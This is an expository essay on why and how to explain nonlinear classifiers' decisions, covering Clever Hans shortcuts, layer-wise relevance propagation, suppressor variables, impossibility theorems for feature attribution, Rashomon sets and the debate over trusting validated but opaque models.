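# Why explain the decisions of nonlinear learning machines: checking soundness, finding new knowledge and detecting erratic behaviour

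## Nonlinear classifiers and the three reasons for explaining their decisions

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to a class. It might label a photograph "horse" or "no horse", or a tissue sample "tumour" or "healthy". Engineers collect correctly labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program, called weights, until the outputs closely match the labels, so nobody writes the classification rule by hand. The trained model takes a new input x and returns a score f(x). In the simplest case, a score above zero means the class is present.

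Many of the most accurate classifiers, such as neural networks, are nonlinear, which means that the weight of a feature can differ from one input to the next. The people who build such a model can measure how often it is right without knowing its decision basis, the features of an input that the output depends on. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gave three reasons for making that basis visible to people. They can check whether a decision is sound, they may learn something about the subject, and they may notice when a model behaves erratically. Each reason depends on a condition, and much of the later dispute is about whether those conditions hold.

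### What a held-out test measures

Researchers usually check a classifier by setting aside part of the labelled data before training, running the trained model on it and counting the errors. This check doesn't explain any of the model's decisions. Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the whole field "turns on one simple trick", splitting the data into training and test sets. The split matters because a model could score perfectly on its training examples by storing them, and would then be useless on new ones.

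Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what the test estimates. For n held-out examples with inputs x_i and labels y_i, the empirical error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(f(x_i), y_i\right)$$

where ℓ is the penalty for one answer, say 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Fifty mistakes in a thousand give an error of 0.05. The quantity people care about is the expected error, the average penalty over an endless supply of fresh examples from the same source. The empirical error is a fair estimate of it on three conditions: the test data played no part in building the model, the examples are independent draws from one and the same distribution, and there are enough of them.

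None of these conditions concerns what the model bases its decisions on. Suppose that every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass and no other animal does. A random split puts grass behind the cows in both the training and test sets, so a model that detects grass gets a perfect test score. That score accurately estimates how the model would do on more photographs from the same collection, but the model fails on a picture of a cow on a beach. The link between grass and the label is a spurious correlation, which means that it holds in the collected data but has nothing to do with the task.

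Models that perform equally well on held-out data can therefore behave very differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes training pipelines that can return many such models. Its examples come from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics, so the problem is not limited to images.

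### The horse behind the name

Psychologists met this problem well before computers. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, was exhibiting a horse called Hans that answered arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. Thousands of people watched, including experienced trick-trainers, and none could find a signal. A commission of thirteen men also reported finding no trickery that September.

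Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, described experiments showing that the horse relied on visual cues from the questioner. Hans was right in 90 to 100 per cent of the tests in each series when the questioner knew the answer, and in at most 10 per cent when the questioner did not. When Pfungst fitted him with large blinders, Hans answered correctly in 89 per cent of the 56 tests in which the questioner was in view, but in only 2 of the 35 in which the questioner was out of sight. The cues were two involuntary movements. People bent slightly forward after asking the question, and the horse began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and the horse stopped.

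Hans had in effect passed a held-out test, since he answered new questions correctly even when strangers asked them in his owner's absence. But every performance had included a questioner who knew the answer and stood in plain view, and changing that exposed the horse. The change also had to reliably block the horse's view. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round them. Counting those doubtful cases as "unseen" would have put Hans's success rate without sight of the questioner at over half, which would have suggested that he needed no visual sign.

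Researchers in machine learning took over the name. Clever Hans behaviour, in a classifier, means giving right answers by relying on a spurious correlation.

### Why weights explain a linear model and not a nonlinear one

For one family of models the decision basis is there to read. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

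In a linear model, feature i contributes w_i x_i to the score, regardless of the other terms in the sum. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* gives this transparency as a main reason why linear models are widely used in the sciences. Lapuschkin and colleagues add that many fields have kept using linear models even where they are less accurate.

Their illustration uses iris flowers. The task is to separate *Iris setosa* from *Iris virginica* and *Iris versicolor* by the length and width of the sepals, the leaf-like outer parts of the flower. The linear classifier uses sepal width to classify every flower. Its boundary is a straight line, and its weights point at right angles to that line, in the same direction everywhere. The nonlinear classifier draws a curved boundary. Near one part of the curve only sepal width matters, near another length matters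 too, and their relative importance varies from flower to flower. The importance of sepal length can therefore be given for each flower, but not as a single value for the whole model.

A simpler example is a score that is the product of two features, f(x) = x₁x₂. Raising x₁ by one raises the score by 3 at the input (2, 3) but lowers it by 3 at (2, −3), so no fixed weight for x₁ could describe its effect at both inputs.

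A single explanation averaged over the data can hide what mattered for each decision. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined how a neural network recognises ships. The wheelhouse mattered most in some pictures, and the sails or the bow in others. The average over all the ship pictures showed only that the middle of the image was important, because photographers usually put ships there.

Linear models are somewhat harder to interpret than this contrast suggests. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, warn that weights mislead when features are measured in different units. For example, recording sepal length in millimetres instead of centimetres makes its weight ten times smaller but changes no decisions. They also note that a model may have too many features for a reader to take in, however simple its form.

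### Relevance scores and heatmaps

An explanation here means any account of what a decision was based on, in a form that people can inspect. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the ideal explanation would extract the whole causal chain from input to output, but nobody had such an explanation in 2019. Most methods provide only a number for each input feature, called a relevance score or attribution, which measures how much that feature contributed to one particular decision. A positive score marks evidence for the class and a negative score marks evidence against it. If the features are pixels, software can colour each pixel by its score and lay the colours over the picture to make a heatmap.

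A pixel's contribution to the output can be defined in different ways, which can highlight different pixels. An early method, sensitivity analysis, scores each pixel by how strongly the output would change if the pixel changed slightly, |∂f/∂x_i|. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) give the example of a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Sensitivity analysis would mark the flowers, because altering those pixels to reveal more of the bird would raise the "rooster" score, even though flowers are not evidence of a rooster. A method that divides the score itself among the pixels marks the red comb and wattle, which are the actual evidence.

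### Layer-wise relevance propagation, step by step

The method behind the 2019 paper is of that dividing kind. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it, and it usually goes by the initials LRP. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs of the layer below, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes on a transformed result. LRP runs through the finished calculation in reverse, from the output score back to the pixels, under a rule of conservation: the relevance in each layer must sum to the same total, so that in the end

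$$\sum_{p} R_p = f(x)$$

where R_p is the relevance of pixel p.

The procedure begins by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to the score f(x). Each neuron j then hands its relevance R_j down to the neurons that fed it. Write z_ij for what neuron i contributed to neuron j, normally i's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. The relevance that i receives, summed over all the neurons j that it feeds, is

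$$R_i = \sum_{j} \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

The fraction is i's share of everything that flowed into j.

For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the first input receives three quarters of the relevance, or 6, and the second receives the remaining 2. The shares add up to 8, as conservation requires. If the first input also receives a relevance of 1 from another neuron, its total is 7. The procedure divides this total among that input's own inputs in the same way, and continues back through the network until it reaches the pixels.

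The formula can produce very large shares when contributions have opposite signs. If the contributions are 3 and −1, the inflow is 2 and the shares are 12 and −4. These still sum to 8, and the minus sign marks the input that reduced the inflow. But if the contributions are 3 and −2.9, the inflow is only 0.1 and the shares become 240 and −232. Practitioners limit this effect by adding a small number ε to the denominator, though some relevance is lost as a result. Another variant ignores negative contributions, so inputs contributing 3 and −1 receive shares of 8 and 0. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the variant with ε in the top layer of one image classifier and the positive-only variant for networks that played video games.

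So the same input to the same neuron can be assigned a relevance of −4 or 0, and both values obey the conservation rule. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many procedures can satisfy, and they warn that conservation alone doesn't guarantee a unique or meaningful result. Their counterexample is a linear model. If two features contribute 5 and −2, the score is 3. Dividing that score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives about 2.1 and 0.9. These values add up to the score, but they present the second feature as evidence for the class when it was evidence against it.

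We therefore need evidence other than the sum that the scores track the model. Samek and colleagues used a perturbation test, in which they replaced patches of a picture with random values, starting with the most relevant patch, and measured how fast the classifier's score fell. Over 5,040 images, it fell much faster when LRP chose the order than when sensitivity analysis did. Deleting words from 4,154 text documents gave the same ranking of the two methods. This is decent evidence that LRP finds inputs the output depends on, and does so better than the older method. As a general test, perturbation is weaker than it looks because, as Du and colleagues point out, whatever replaces a patch may itself count as evidence. For example, the model may detect grass if part of a picture is covered in green. The test also doesn't measure what a person will conclude from the heatmap.

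Relevance scores explain a decision in terms of the model's inputs, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applied this method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, so people have a better chance of naming these features.

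### The three reasons and their conditions

In an appendix, Lapuschkin and colleagues discuss the limits of testing before giving their reasons for explaining a model's decisions. They grant that one could, in theory, learn how a model solves its task by observing its responses to independent test data, but in practice this would mean trying every possible variation of the input, and there are far too many. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, while the photograph collection they studied holds 9,963 pictures. They add that real test sets are often small and unrepresentative.

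The argument is right that there are too many variations to test, but estimating an error rate doesn't require testing them all. A few thousand independent draws are enough if the inputs in use resemble those in the test. If they don't, the estimate can be wrong. Each explanation covers only one decision on one input, so explanations can't cover every variation either, but they can suggest which one to try. Once a heatmap highlights a source tag in the corner of horse pictures, as one did in the 2019 study, researchers can remove the tag and check whether the classifier's answer changes. Pfungst had to find the equivalent experiment without such a hint.

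The first reason for explaining decisions is to check their soundness, which applies where "we know what the decision should be based on". People can then compare the model's basis for a decision with the right one and judge its soundness "according to human standards". Knowing the right basis is easy for horses, but harder in a field where experts disagree. A model may also use a good feature that no expert has thought of, which would count as a fault under a strict reading of the standard.

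If people do not know the right basis for a decision "but we can trust the system", the explanation may yield new knowledge of the domain. The paper's example is a classifier of splice sites in genes, whose explanations point to stretches of DNA worth studying. The paper claims only that such results might increase understanding, or at least narrow down where to look. But the trust is hard to justify. By assumption, nobody can check the decision basis against what is known, so the trust presumably has to come from the model's record on test data, and the paper has just argued that such a record cannot distinguish a valid strategy from a spurious one.

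The last reason for explaining decisions is to detect erratic behaviour, meaning decisions made on a basis that is unusual for the model or unintended by its makers. Even people who cannot make sense of an explanation, for instance because they are not experts in the field, may use it for this purpose. The appendix gives the horse pictures as an example again, but they are really a case of checking soundness, since anyone who sees the tag lit up understands at once what is wrong. Spectral relevance analysis, the paper's procedure for grouping the heatmaps of a whole dataset, is a better example because software can find an odd group before anyone has interpreted it. Du and colleagues point out that when an explanation looks strange, it is extremely hard to tell whether the model or the explanation method misbehaved. This problem is most serious when non-experts look for erratic behaviour,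 because only a reader who understands the subject has some chance of telling the two apart.

### Other lists of reasons

Other lists of reasons overlap with this one. Samek and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2019 paper, had earlier named verifying the system, improving it, learning from it, and complying with legislation. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, give six reasons: validation, debugging, transparency and trust, ethics, data exploration, and discovery. Checking and discovering appear on every list, but catching erratic behaviour without understanding it does not. The closest reason is debugging, but as Allen and colleagues describe it, debugging starts after something has gone wrong and proceeds by understanding the model.

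The three reasons also overlap. Samek and colleagues and Du and colleagues both cite a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more intensively. Samek and colleagues present the case as a failure that verification would catch, while Du and colleagues list it under knowledge discovery. Both descriptions are fair, because the explanation revealed a fact about hospital care as well as a dangerous basis for deciding whom to treat.

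Legal compliance is a separate reason for explaining decisions, because a bank may have to give a rejected applicant an explanation even if it neither improves the model nor teaches anyone anything. Samek and colleagues cite European rules that they read as a "right to explanation". *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) puts forensic and compliance uses in their own category, in which people demand the true reason for a decision, while *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study, classes compliance under explaining in order to justify. Experiments on models can test the three reasons of 2019, which are claims about what explanations achieve, but whether a law requires an explanation is a question for lawyers.

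### What would count as evidence

To support the claim about soundness, researchers would first have to show that the explanation matches the model's real basis for its decisions. They can establish this most cleanly by deliberately adding a spurious correlation, so that they know the correct finding in advance. They would then have to show that people who see the explanation catch flawed models more often than people who see only the test results, without also rejecting sound models more often.

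A claimed discovery needs confirmation from outside the model, through new patients, a laboratory experiment or, in mathematics, a proof. Allen and colleagues observe that an explanation computed after training misleads if either the model or the explanation method fails to capture the process that produced the data, so a plausible interpretation of a heatmap does not confirm a discovery. It would also help to know how many of a method's suggestions failed, since people publish the successes.

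A blind experiment is the natural way to test whether explanations help detect erratic behaviour. Researchers would run an automatic screen on the explanations of models with known faults and of models without any, with nobody interpreting the results, and count the faults it flags and the false alarms. They would then run the same screen on the raw inputs or on the models' outputs alone. If it catches as many faults that way, the explanations have not improved detection.

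## Mathematical results on what an explanation can establish

Theorists can partly determine what an explanation establishes by taking a problem small enough to understand completely, deriving the relevance scores and comparing them with the truth. A reader who sees a high score for a feature may conclude that the model depends on that feature, that the feature is associated with the label, or that changing it in the world would change the outcome. Even with only two features, one of these conclusions can be true while another is false.

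### Suppressor variables

Suppose the label y is either 1 or −1 and an instrument measures it imperfectly. Its reading is the signal plus some noise, x₁ = y + e. A second sensor picks up only the noise, x₂ = e. Nobody could predict the label from x₂ alone, because the noise has nothing to do with it. Yet the best model uses x₂:

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = (y + e) - e = y$$

This model is always right, whereas a model without x₂ would have to guess from a noisy reading.

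If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the features x₁ and x₂ are 4 and 3. They contribute 4 and −3 to the score, which add up to the correct answer, 1. If the noise is −3 instead, the contributions are −2 and 3. Now x₂ looks like the only evidence for the class and x₁ like evidence against it, although all the information about the label is in x₁. The contributions accurately describe the model's arithmetic, but it would be a mistake to infer from them that x₂ is linked to the label.

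A feature like x₂ is a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the label but helps the model cancel noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease is associated with blood pressure but not with age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model then corrects for age, so age receives a relevance score. In photographs, lighting or weather could be suppressor variables.

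A doctor who knows that age has no bearing on the disease might see that score and reject a sound model. Age might also score highly because of a spurious correlation, if older patients happened to be ill more often in the training data. *Feature salience - not task-informativeness - drives machine learning model explanations* (2026) concludes that attributions alone cannot distinguish suppression from reliance on such a shortcut. The difference matters because engineers should remove a shortcut, but removing a suppressor makes the model worse. Keeping a suppressor also carries a risk, because if someone replaces the second sensor and its readings no longer match the noise in the first, subtracting them adds error.

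### Which methods give a suppressor a score

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for popular explanation methods on a slightly more general problem. Only x₁ contains the signal, and both features contain Gaussian noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The weights of the best linear model then have the ratio

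$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor has no information about the label, but its weight is zero only if the two noises are uncorrelated. In one setting (c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5), the ratio of its weight to that of the informative feature, which has all the information about the label, is about −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. In other settings it is more than twice as large, so a reader who looks only at the top-ranked features can still mistake the suppressor for an informative feature.

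| Method | What it measures | Score of the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How steeply the output changes with the feature | Not zero |
| LIME | Weights of a simple linear model fitted around one input | Not zero |
| SHAP | Average change in the expected output once the feature is known | Not zero |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up along a path from a reference input | Not zero |
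| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy after shuffling the feature | Not zero |
| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the model's output | Zero |
| FIRM | How far the average output varies with the feature | Zero |

LRP also gives the suppressor a nonzero score, because in a linear model it returns the contributions, here 4 and −3. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found this for LRP in simulations.

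Pattern and FIRM succeed because they use the training data as well as the model. In the example, the output always equals y, and y does not vary with the noise, so the covariance between x₂ and the output is zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal, which fits a linear model around one input and converts that model's weights in a similar way. PatternLocal reduced false-positive attributions on a benchmark of nonlinear image tasks with known answers.

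These results show that suppressors can mislead, but not how often they do. *Scrutinizing XAI* acknowledges that their effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### What would make an explanation correct

Haufe and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of a definition of feature importance. Developers usually begin with an algorithm and then call whatever it highlights important, so nobody can say when the algorithm is wrong. Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which any single feature that a method marks as important must have a statistical association with the label. They regard this as necessary for diagnosing models, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions.

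The requirement would exclude suppressors, but it fits the other cases less well. Grass meets the requirement in a collection where every cow stands on grass, because grass is associated with the label there. The authors accept this and call the property necessary but not sufficient. A harder case is a label that equals the product of two independent features, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Neither feature alone is associated with the label, though together they determine it, so a method with the property would have to give both a score of zero. Nonlinear classifiers are useful partly because they can find such combinations, and Wilming and colleagues say they did not study interacting features.

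Researchers also disagree about what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If we hold x₁ fixed and change x₂, the output of x₁ − x₂ changes, so x₂ is part of the decision basis as this field usually understands it. But across the data the output is independent of x₂, and Haufe and colleagues argue that such cases cast doubt on the notion of a model "using" a feature. The ordinary notion seems good enough for checking a model, provided the checker also asks what role the feature plays in the model.

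Haufe and colleagues propose starting from what people need to know. A regulator may ask whether sex unduly affects a hiring model, a doctor may ask whether a feature is biologically relevant, and a developer may ask which inputs the model does not need. They maintain that no single explanation answers all these questions. They want researchers to state each question formally, design a method for it, analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers before turning to secondary qualities such as robustness.

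### The impossibility theorems

Suppressors leave one modest use of relevance scores intact, which is describing how the model behaves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, attacked that use too. Their theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores φ_j add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over some comparison inputs, called the baseline μ:

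$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. LRP's conservation rule resembles completeness, but LRP uses a network's internal connections as well as the function it computes, so the theorems as stated do not cover it.

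The user in their set-up wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved a little. A model with a single feature is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the input x = 1. Completeness then forces the score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between:

- The constant model f(x) = 1 has a score of 0 and never responds to the feature.
- The model f(x) = |2x − 1| also has a score of 0, but near x = 1 its output rises by 2 for every unit of x.
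- The model that equals 2x up to x = ½ and stays at 1 afterwards has a score of 1, but near x = 1 it doesn't respond at all.

A score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature, and a positive score doesn't show that raising the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any score and any behaviour near the input, there is a model with both. Their proof requires that the baseline include values outside this neighbourhood of the input, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks easily meet the second requirement.

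They then treat the user as someone running a statistical test. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour that the model has, and specificity the probability of correctly reporting its absence, each for the least favourable model. Any test that relies only on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, so in this sense the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

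The weakness of this result is that it concerns the least favourable models, which training might never produce. But the authors show that in a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the model's response for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, and used explanation methods to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in accuracy in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

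The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it seems, because each "feature" was one pixel and the test covered only small changes to that pixel. A person reading a heatmap looks at a whole region, such as a source tag, and wants to know what would happen if it were removed. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments don't show how often scores mislead about regions.

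Several uses of explanations remain valid despite these results. For linear models, the scores recover the model's behaviour exactly. The gradient always gives the correct effect of sufficiently small changes to the input. A complete score still correctly measures a feature's share of the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline.

Agreement between methods does not justify the inference either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for smooth enough models, any method that has these two properties and meets one further condition gives the gradient multiplied by the input, plus a remainder. Two methods may therefore agree because they share assumptions, not because they have independently found the same fact.

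### True to the model or true to the data

When features are correlated, people can disagree about the right score for a feature even if they know the model completely. A feature's SHAP score is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the input's features one at a time. The score therefore depends on what is assumed about the features still hidden. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of filling them in. The interventional version uses values from the whole dataset, ignoring correlations with the revealed features. The observational version uses values typical of cases that share the revealed features.

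Take two features with average 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8, and a model that uses only the first, f(x) = x₁. Consider a person with a value of 1 on both. In the interventional version, revealing x₂ changes nothing, so the scores are 1 and 0. In the observational version the order matters:

- If x₁ comes first, the expected output rises from 0 to 1, and x₂ then adds nothing.
- If x₂ comes first, the expected output rises to 0.8, because people with x₂ = 1 have an average x₁ of 0.8. Revealing x₁ adds the last 0.2.

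Averaging the two orders gives x₁ a score of 0.6 and x₂ a score of 0.4, although the model never reads x₂.

Chen and colleagues saw this in survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, yet observational SHAP gave it credit because it is correlated with the other measurements. That would mislead someone checking which inputs the model uses, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model is reconstructing a sensitive feature from others.

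The interventional version has a different drawback. It may evaluate the model on an impossible combination of features, such as a very large waist with a very low body mass index. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates how such combinations fall well outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between interventional and observational rankings depends on the purpose. In a test on a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features and reset the top ones to the average. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, because resetting a feature the model doesn't use has no effect. In a second test, they used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40, because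 a sparse model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others.

The gene experiment is favourable to the method because the simulated response was a plain sum of gene activities plus noise. Even in the two-feature problem of Wilming and colleagues, the observational version gives the suppressor a score. Being true to the data in this sense means sharing credit among correlated features, which does not identify causes.

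### Many equally accurate models

The sparse gene model had to choose among features that would have served almost equally well. In the extreme case, two features are always equal in the data. Then every model of the form

$$f(x) = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2$$

gives the same outputs whatever a is. With a = 1 the model uses only x₁, with a = 0 only x₂, and with a = 2 it counts x₂ negatively. No test on data from the same source can separate these models, because they make identical predictions. They would differ only if someone changed one feature without the other.

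The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model in a class F whose loss is within ε of the best:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{f \in F : L(f) \le \min_{f' \in F} L(f') + \varepsilon\}$$

According to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), Breiman had already observed that feature scores varied between such models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who advocates interpretable models, told Scallan (2026) in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* that a variable may be important in one good model and unimportant in another.

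Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this into a theorem and checked it with the proof assistant Lean. They require a ranking of features to agree with the model's own scores, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order. Suppose one trained model scores income above debt and an equally good one scores debt above income. Any ranking that orders the two features and stays the same for both models must contradict one of them. The proof takes four lines and follows almost directly from the definitions.

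The paper's survey of 77 public datasets found unstable feature rankings in 68 per cent of them. The paper recommends averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. This stabilises the ranking, but the average may not describe any individual model, including the one in use.

For inference about the world, ties better reflect the evidence. If x₁ causes a disease and x₂ is only a marker that accompanies it, an accurate model can use either, and even a perfect explanation of that model won't show which to treat. Researchers can measure a variable's importance across the whole Rashomon set, as *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes, and look for variables that matter in every good model. Such variables are a stronger basis for a hypothesis than one model's heatmap. This method still can't reveal a cause that nobody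 recorded, so the paper also addresses unobserved confounding.

### Narrower questions and direct interventions

Defenders of explanation methods can accept all of these results and claim less for the scores. Biecek and Samek (2024) argue in *Position* that explanations should serve to question models, for example to find their bugs, and not to justify them. Samek also co-wrote the 2019 paper. The distinction has some force, because a strange score that prompts a test can be useful even if many such scores turn out to be harmless. To justify a model, however, people need to be able to count the absence of a strange score as evidence in the model's favour, and the theorems show that they can't.

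Some narrower questions do have guaranteed answers, such as when a feature can be discarded. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a feature cannot safely be dropped just because its SHAP score is zero on every data point. They constructed a model on data lying in a ring that depends on both features, although one of them scores zero at every point of the ring. This is possible because SHAP also evaluates the model off the ring, where the model's values can be chosen to cancel the dependence. Shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores solves the problem, because all combinations of values can then occur. If a feature's score is zero over all those combinations, the model does not depend on it there, which a zero score at a single input would not establish.

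Other papers change what is scored or what the explanation guarantees. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions of correlated features, but that scores for groups of features can work. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) belongs to a small literature on certifying limited properties, such as whether an explanation still holds when more features are added.

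*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging an explanation by the decision it supports. It treats debugging as a choice in which a developer sees the inputs, predictions and explanations, then selects a repaired model. The developer's success is measured by how well that model does on test data, which makes the explanation's benefit measurable. But if the test data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, a model repaired to ignore it will look like a failure, so the test set has to be chosen with care.

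The most direct reply is to change the input and observe the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for a model whose output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature. To detect a response of at least ε within a range δ, a user tries n random values. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92 per cent for one feature. For ten features that may act together, the paper's estimate is roughly 20,000 evaluations for a sensitivity over 90 per cent. Using a heatmap to choose which features to test could reduce that number.

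Researchers can also intervene on features inside a network. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on small language models and named features after the words they were most active on. In 45 per cent of cases, removing a feature harmed predictions of the word it was named after more than other predictions, compared with 0.5 per cent for matched control features. The names were therefore far better than chance, but more than half lacked this support.

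Faithfulness tests, such as the perturbation test that Samek and colleagues ran, rest on the same idea as interventions. Haufe and colleagues object that deleting a suppressor also damages performance, so a method that highlights the suppressor scores well on the test. The objection is fair if "faithful" means "related to the label", but the test gives the right answer if it means "faithful to the model". Tests that randomise a network's weights and check whether its heatmaps change likewise assess only how the heatmaps relate to the model.

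Changing a feature and also checking the data for its association with the label can distinguish some cases. If the change alters the output but the feature has no association with the label, alone or in combination with features independent of it, the feature is probably a suppressor. If it is associated with the label, it may be a genuine sign or a spurious one. Distinguishing these requires knowledge of the task, or data from another source, because no calculation on the same data is enough.

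### Consequences for the three reasons

For checking soundness, the impossibility theorems matter most. A heatmap that does not highlight the source tag does not prove that the classifier ignores it, so a clean explanation is weak grounds for approval. Suppressors cause the opposite error, leading checkers to reject a good model. Model multiplicity does little harm here because the check concerns only the model in use, although checkers have to repeat it after retraining. Checkers who use SHAP should prefer the interventional version.

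Suppressors and the Rashomon set are most damaging to the aim of finding new knowledge. High accuracy does not protect against either problem, because the model x₁ − x₂ is perfectly accurate and every member of a Rashomon set may be too. Observational scores and averages over many models can at least produce better lists of candidates to test.

None of the theorems directly addresses the detection of erratic behaviour, since a screen only needs scores that look different when something is wrong, but they do suggest how a screen could fail. It could miss a fault, because two models that behave differently near an input can have identical scores there. It could also raise a false alarm over a suppressor, whose contribution in the example went from −3 to 3 when the noise changed sign, even though the model was right both times.

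## Arguments over whether accuracy alone justifies trust

If relevance scores establish so little, perhaps people should check only how well a model performs and stop asking for explanations. Several philosophers defend a version of this view, and their best examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still not sure how it works. Few people would call these prescriptions irresponsible, because doctors had good evidence that the drugs helped.

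### The case for validation without explanation

Demanding explanations makes sense in fields such as structural engineering, where people can say why a bridge will stand. Medicine has no comparable knowledge of causes for many diseases, and acting on a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, believing that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They had more cancers and more deaths than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial.

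Defenders of validation conclude that where causal knowledge is limited, careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation of the mechanism. They add that a general preference for explainable models would harm patients if those models missed more tumours. They don't consider a good score on held-out data sufficient, and want developers to name the exact task, test the model on data from several places, run a trial that compares it with current practice and measures what happens to patients, and keep auditing the model once it is in use.

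Reliabilism, a general theory of knowledge, supports the view that accuracy alone can justify trust. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes computational reliabilism, which applies this theory to computers: researchers may believe an algorithm's results if it yields trustworthy results most of the time. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) concludes that opacity is irrelevant to reliability, because developers establish reliability entirely by testing. But the paper treats reliability as only one requirement, because people also want important decisions to follow their community's rules, and a reliable model could break them.

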